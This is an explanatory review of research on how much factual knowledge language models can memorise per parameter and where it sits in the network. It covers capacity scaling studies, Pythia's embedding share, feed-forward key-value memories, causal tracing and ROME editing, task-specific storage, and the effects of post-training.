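Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models of up to 500 million parameters on a table of company records and counted how many facts each could memorise with at least 95% accuracy. This number grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million non-embedding parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. From a similar line for Wikidata, they estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion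 parameters, or 67 per fact, to memorise all 15 billion Wikidata facts in 100 passes through the data.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) trained small models to fill in the missing name in sentences made from Wikidata facts, such as the one giving Barack Obama's birthplace. At 80% accuracy, a model with 55 million parameters could store 1 million facts and one with 160 million could store 7 million. The larger model stored seven times as many facts with about three times as many parameters, so capacity was not proportional to size, although they describe the growth as linear.

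The 160-million-parameter model only had to produce a list of numbers close to the one that stood for the right name in a separate, fixed table of 6 million entries. This was easier than spelling out the name. Choosing among 6 million names takes at most 22.5 bits, so the model's 5.6 million correct answers amount to at most 0.8 bits per parameter, well below the limit that Allen-Zhu and Li found.

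| Study | What the models memorised | Parameters | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1 to 500 million | about 2 bits per parameter |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | about 0.1 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per name | up to about 0.3 million | 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter on larger sets |
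| Lu and colleagues | Wikidata facts, 100 passes | up to 500 million | 1 fact per 67 parameters (outside embeddings) |
| Heinzerling and Inui | Wikidata facts | 55 and 160 million | 1 fact per 55 and per 23 parameters |

### Why ordinary training falls short

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 160 million parameters could hold 320 million bits, or 40 megabytes, and one with 70 billion could hold 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes. If a fact takes 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million answers, the small model has room for 16 million facts and the large one for 7 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the 14 billion bits of a 7-billion-parameter model would exceed the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They estimated that these sources contain 20.5 billion words and judged, without measuring, that the words hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

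Real models store far less than their theoretical capacity. Pythia-160M recalled only 13% of the 2,146 facts in the test by Fouilhé and colleagues. Training didn't store the rest, even though the model had room for them. At 20 bits each, all 2,146 facts would take up about 43,000 bits, or just over 0.01% of the model's theoretical capacity.

Much of the reason is how often each fact is repeated in training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1 when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. Lu and colleagues found that their models could memorise almost nothing to their 95% standard in fewer than 35 passes through the training data, and that capacity levelled off only at about 1,000 passes. The capital of the United States may well appear 1,000 times in a single pass through Wikipedia, but most facts appear far less often.

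Other text also takes up space in the parameters. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed each token of useful biography with seven tokens of "junk". The table converts their results into approximate bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

| Appearances of each useful fact | Junk tokens per useful token | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.8 |
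| 300 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 100, with a marker before useful text | 7 | 0.5 |

At 0.05 bits per parameter, the 160-million-parameter model would hold 8 million bits of useful facts instead of 320 million. Starting every useful passage with the same special token recovered much of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org, which a model can learn to associate with text worth remembering. This may partly explain why carefully selected training text helped the smallest SmolLM models so much.

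Models also waste space by storing related facts separately. Lu and colleagues trained a model with 41 million parameters to give a company's registration number from its name and its name from the number. Learning both directions for the same companies was as hard as learning one direction for some companies and the other direction for others. When they trained a model on two kinds of fact, one after the other, the later facts overwrote many of the earlier ones.

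Better training might avoid some of this waste. Basareh and colleagues found that facts that hold in both directions, such as who is whose sibling, fit into smaller models than unrelated facts did, but only when they tuned several training settings for each model. The advantage disappeared when they tuned just two, as earlier studies had.

Li cites the range of 2 to 4 bits as the theoretical link between a model's size and how much it can recall. The link is loose because no real model has seen each fact 1,000 times in clean text. A capacity proportional to size is also consistent with test scores that grow with the logarithm of size, given how tests sample facts.

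### How much of a small model is vocabulary

The parameter count in a small model's name overstates the size of the network that does the processing. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 entries. In the 160-million-parameter model, each entry has 768 numbers in the embedding table and another 768 in the output weights, which turn the last activation into token probabilities. These numbers account for 77 million of the model's parameters. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* gives exact counts for several sizes.

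| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in the layers | Share in embeddings and output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70.4 million | 18.9 million | 73% |
| Pythia-160M | 162.3 million | 85.1 million | 48% |
| Pythia-410M | 405.3 million | 302.3 million | 25% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,012 million | 806 million | 20% |

By 2.8 billion parameters, the share is down to about 9%, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026).

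GPT-2 uses one embedding table for both input and output. If Pythia-160M did the same, it would have 123.7 million parameters, almost as many as GPT-2 small. Biderman and colleagues list OPT-125M as having the same architecture as Pythia-160M and the same number of parameters in its layers, even though the number in Pythia-160M's name is 28% higher.

The measured effect of size also depends on which parameters are counted. In the test by Fouilhé and colleagues, the recall of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters rose by about 21 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, but by 19 points per tenfold increase in layer parameters.

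Embeddings can store facts, as the one-layer models of Basareh and colleagues show, but each name in those models had its own embedding row. In an ordinary vocabulary, "Ouagadougou" may be split into four pieces that also appear in other words, which makes their rows poorly suited to storing which country it is the capital of. Pythia-160M probably has to store most of its facts about such names in the 85 million parameters of its layers, which would hold 170 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

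### Feed-forward layers as memories

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each token's activation separately. The feed-forward parts have about two-thirds of the parameters in the layers. In Pythia-160M, they have 57 million parameters and the attention parts have 28 million.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read what the feed-forward part does. It contains a large number of pairs, each made up of a key k and a value v, which are lists of numbers like the activation x. Leaving out a constant term, the output is

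f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + f(x·k₃) v₃ + …

where f turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose that x is (1, 2), the first key is (2, 1) and the second is (−1, 0). Then x·k₁ is 4 and x·k₂ is −1, so the layer adds four times the first value to its output and none of the second. If the first key matches text about Poland's government and its value raises the probability of "Warsaw", the pair acts as a memory.

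Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They asked graduate students to look for patterns in the training passages that activated each key most strongly, and the students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers mostly responded to topics, such as television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top prediction matched the next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random word.

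These patterns are kinds of text, not facts, so the study doesn't show that one pair holds one fact. The layers' outputs suggest that it doesn't, because a prediction is usually the sum of hundreds of small contributions. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual pairs' top predictions.

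### How causal tracing works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

In the clean run, they record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the input no longer identifies the building and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the model uses to answer.

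Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters). The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs around a layer recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

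From this they proposed that once the model has processed the subject's full name, feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and attention later carries the relevant information to the end of the sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in all four models it traced, though retrieval was more spread out in the models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right.

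Meng and colleagues then tested the idea by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats one feed-forward weight matrix as a table of keys and values. It finds the key that the model produces for "Space Needle" and a value that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the key returns that value, with as little effect as possible on other keys. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where tracing had found them.

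### Edits work where tracing finds nothing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two results agree for individual facts. If an edit works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, and edited each one in several layers.

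They found no relation between the tracing result and the success of an edit. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that the usual methods edit, but edits in the usual layers still worked.

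A ceiling effect may partly explain this. The edits in layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible change on average, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed a version of the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. In that version, tracing results were related to editing success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

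The edits therefore don't confirm where the fact is stored, because changing one layer can override a fact stored elsewhere. Tracing follows activations, so it can show where information about Seattle is present while the model reads a sentence, but the weights that supplied it may be in any earlier layer.

The location found by tracing isn't stable either. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. Models can also store facts without feed-forward parts. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all of these parts from their models, the remaining parameters still held about 2 bits each after 1,000 appearances of each fact. After 100 appearances, removing them cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, so feed-forward parts seem to help a model learn facts from fewer repetitions.

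*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a much narrower location. It searched seven models for single neurons (one key-value pair each) that respond to one particular person or thing in any sentence, and found them mostly in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a neuron stopped the model from recalling facts about that subject but not about others. For most subjects, activating the neuron was enough to bring back correct answers, even when the prompt didn't name the subject. The effects varied between model families. A single neuron is unlikely to hold all of a model's facts about a person, so these neurons may work like index entries that later layers use to find the facts.

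### Different tasks, different parameters

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model keeps a single copy of each fact and uses it for every task. They followed 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using six tasks that included completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from four options and judging a statement true or false. If all tasks drew on one store, a fact that the model could already retrieve in one task should be available in any other task that it had learned to do. The fact was unavailable in the other task in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could check. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

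On its own, this result doesn't require separate stores, because a model with too few bits to produce a fact may still recognise it. The detailed figures fit this explanation. In other tasks (excluding true-false judgement), facts the model had learned to recognise were available in 3–42% of cases, compared with 40–90% for facts it had learned to produce.

Their second experiment is harder to explain that way. In four post-trained models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads (the units that make up the attention part) whose removal would make a model fail on one fact in one task and change little else. They found such sets for every task. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, removing a set lowered accuracy by 29–89% on the fact and task it was found for, but by no more than 8% on the same fact in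 other tasks or on other facts in the same task.

Removing the parts a model uses to judge a fact true or false can therefore leave it able to complete a sentence stating that fact. This is another reason why a model can pass one kind of test and fail another on the same fact. It may also partly explain why written reasoning helps. On a set of landmarks and their countries, Gemma-2-9B lost 20–72% of its accuracy when the parts for one task were removed and it answered directly, but 12–30% when it reasoned first, possibly because it could reach the fact through other parts.

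The experiment doesn't rule out that the model also has a shared store. The search penalised any set whose removal damaged other tasks, so it would have missed parameters that all tasks use. Some of the parts it found may help the model retrieve the fact for a type of question without storing the fact themselves. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that parameters outside these sets may contribute, and they tested mainly well-known facts.

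### What post-training does to stored facts

Post-training could change where a model stores facts, which would make it hard to compare base models with post-trained ones. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such changes in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used a form of causal tracing with pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". While a model judged the false statement, they replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the true statement and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE".

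The maps of influential activations were almost the same before and after post-training. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the maps for the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama was 0.98 to 0.998. These figures probably overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, and shared zeros raise a correlation. The largest difference at any single point was between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

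They also moved activations between the two versions. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training seems to keep the base model's way of representing facts and add new ways that the base model can't use. The objection to tracing applies here too, since similar activations don't prove that the same weights hold the facts. But the result suggests that when post-training changes a model's score on a factual test, the cause is more often a change in how the model uses its knowledge than a loss of facts.

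### What scaling curves can and can't locate

The capacity experiments support the claim that a model's total parameter count limits how many facts it can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this applies to mixture-of-experts models too. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but a dense model with the same total had only 1.3 times its capacity.

Facts also appear to be spread widely across the parameters. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 didn't reduce capacity, even in models that already held an average of 2 bits of facts per parameter. Since an 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits, at least a quarter of the parameters in those models must hold facts. These models were filled to capacity with invented biographies. An ordinary model that holds far less could keep its facts in a smaller part of the network.

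A curve of accuracy against size can't show which part of a model stores facts, because developers enlarge all parts together. Between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the feed-forward and attention parameters both grow about 3.6-fold, the number of layers doubles and the embeddings grow by a third. Any of these changes could cause a higher score. Separating their effects requires models that differ in only one respect, such as models with and without feed-forward parts. Basareh and colleagues varied only the number of layers, from 1 to 16, and found that capacity grew more slowly than depth, though the deeper models might have stored more with longer training.

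Above-chance scores from very small models show that a network with about 85 million parameters in its layers retains some facts after ordinary training, so recall doesn't depend on anything that appears only in large models. The scores are very little evidence of how much of its capacity such a network uses. OPT-125M's score on BEAR, corrected for guessing, is equivalent to knowing about 950 facts. Choosing among 23 answers takes 4.5 bits, so these facts account for roughly 4,300 bits, in a model that could hold 250 million at 2 bits per parameter.

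The small models' scores don't show where facts are stored. The tracing and removal experiments used models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, and such experiments usually start from facts that the model already gets right. A very small model gets few facts right, but tracing could still work on a forced choice between two answers. A researcher would measure how restoring each activation changes the difference between the log-probabilities of "Warsaw" and "London", much as Du and colleagues did with "TRUE" and "FALSE". The model wouldn't need to produce either name.
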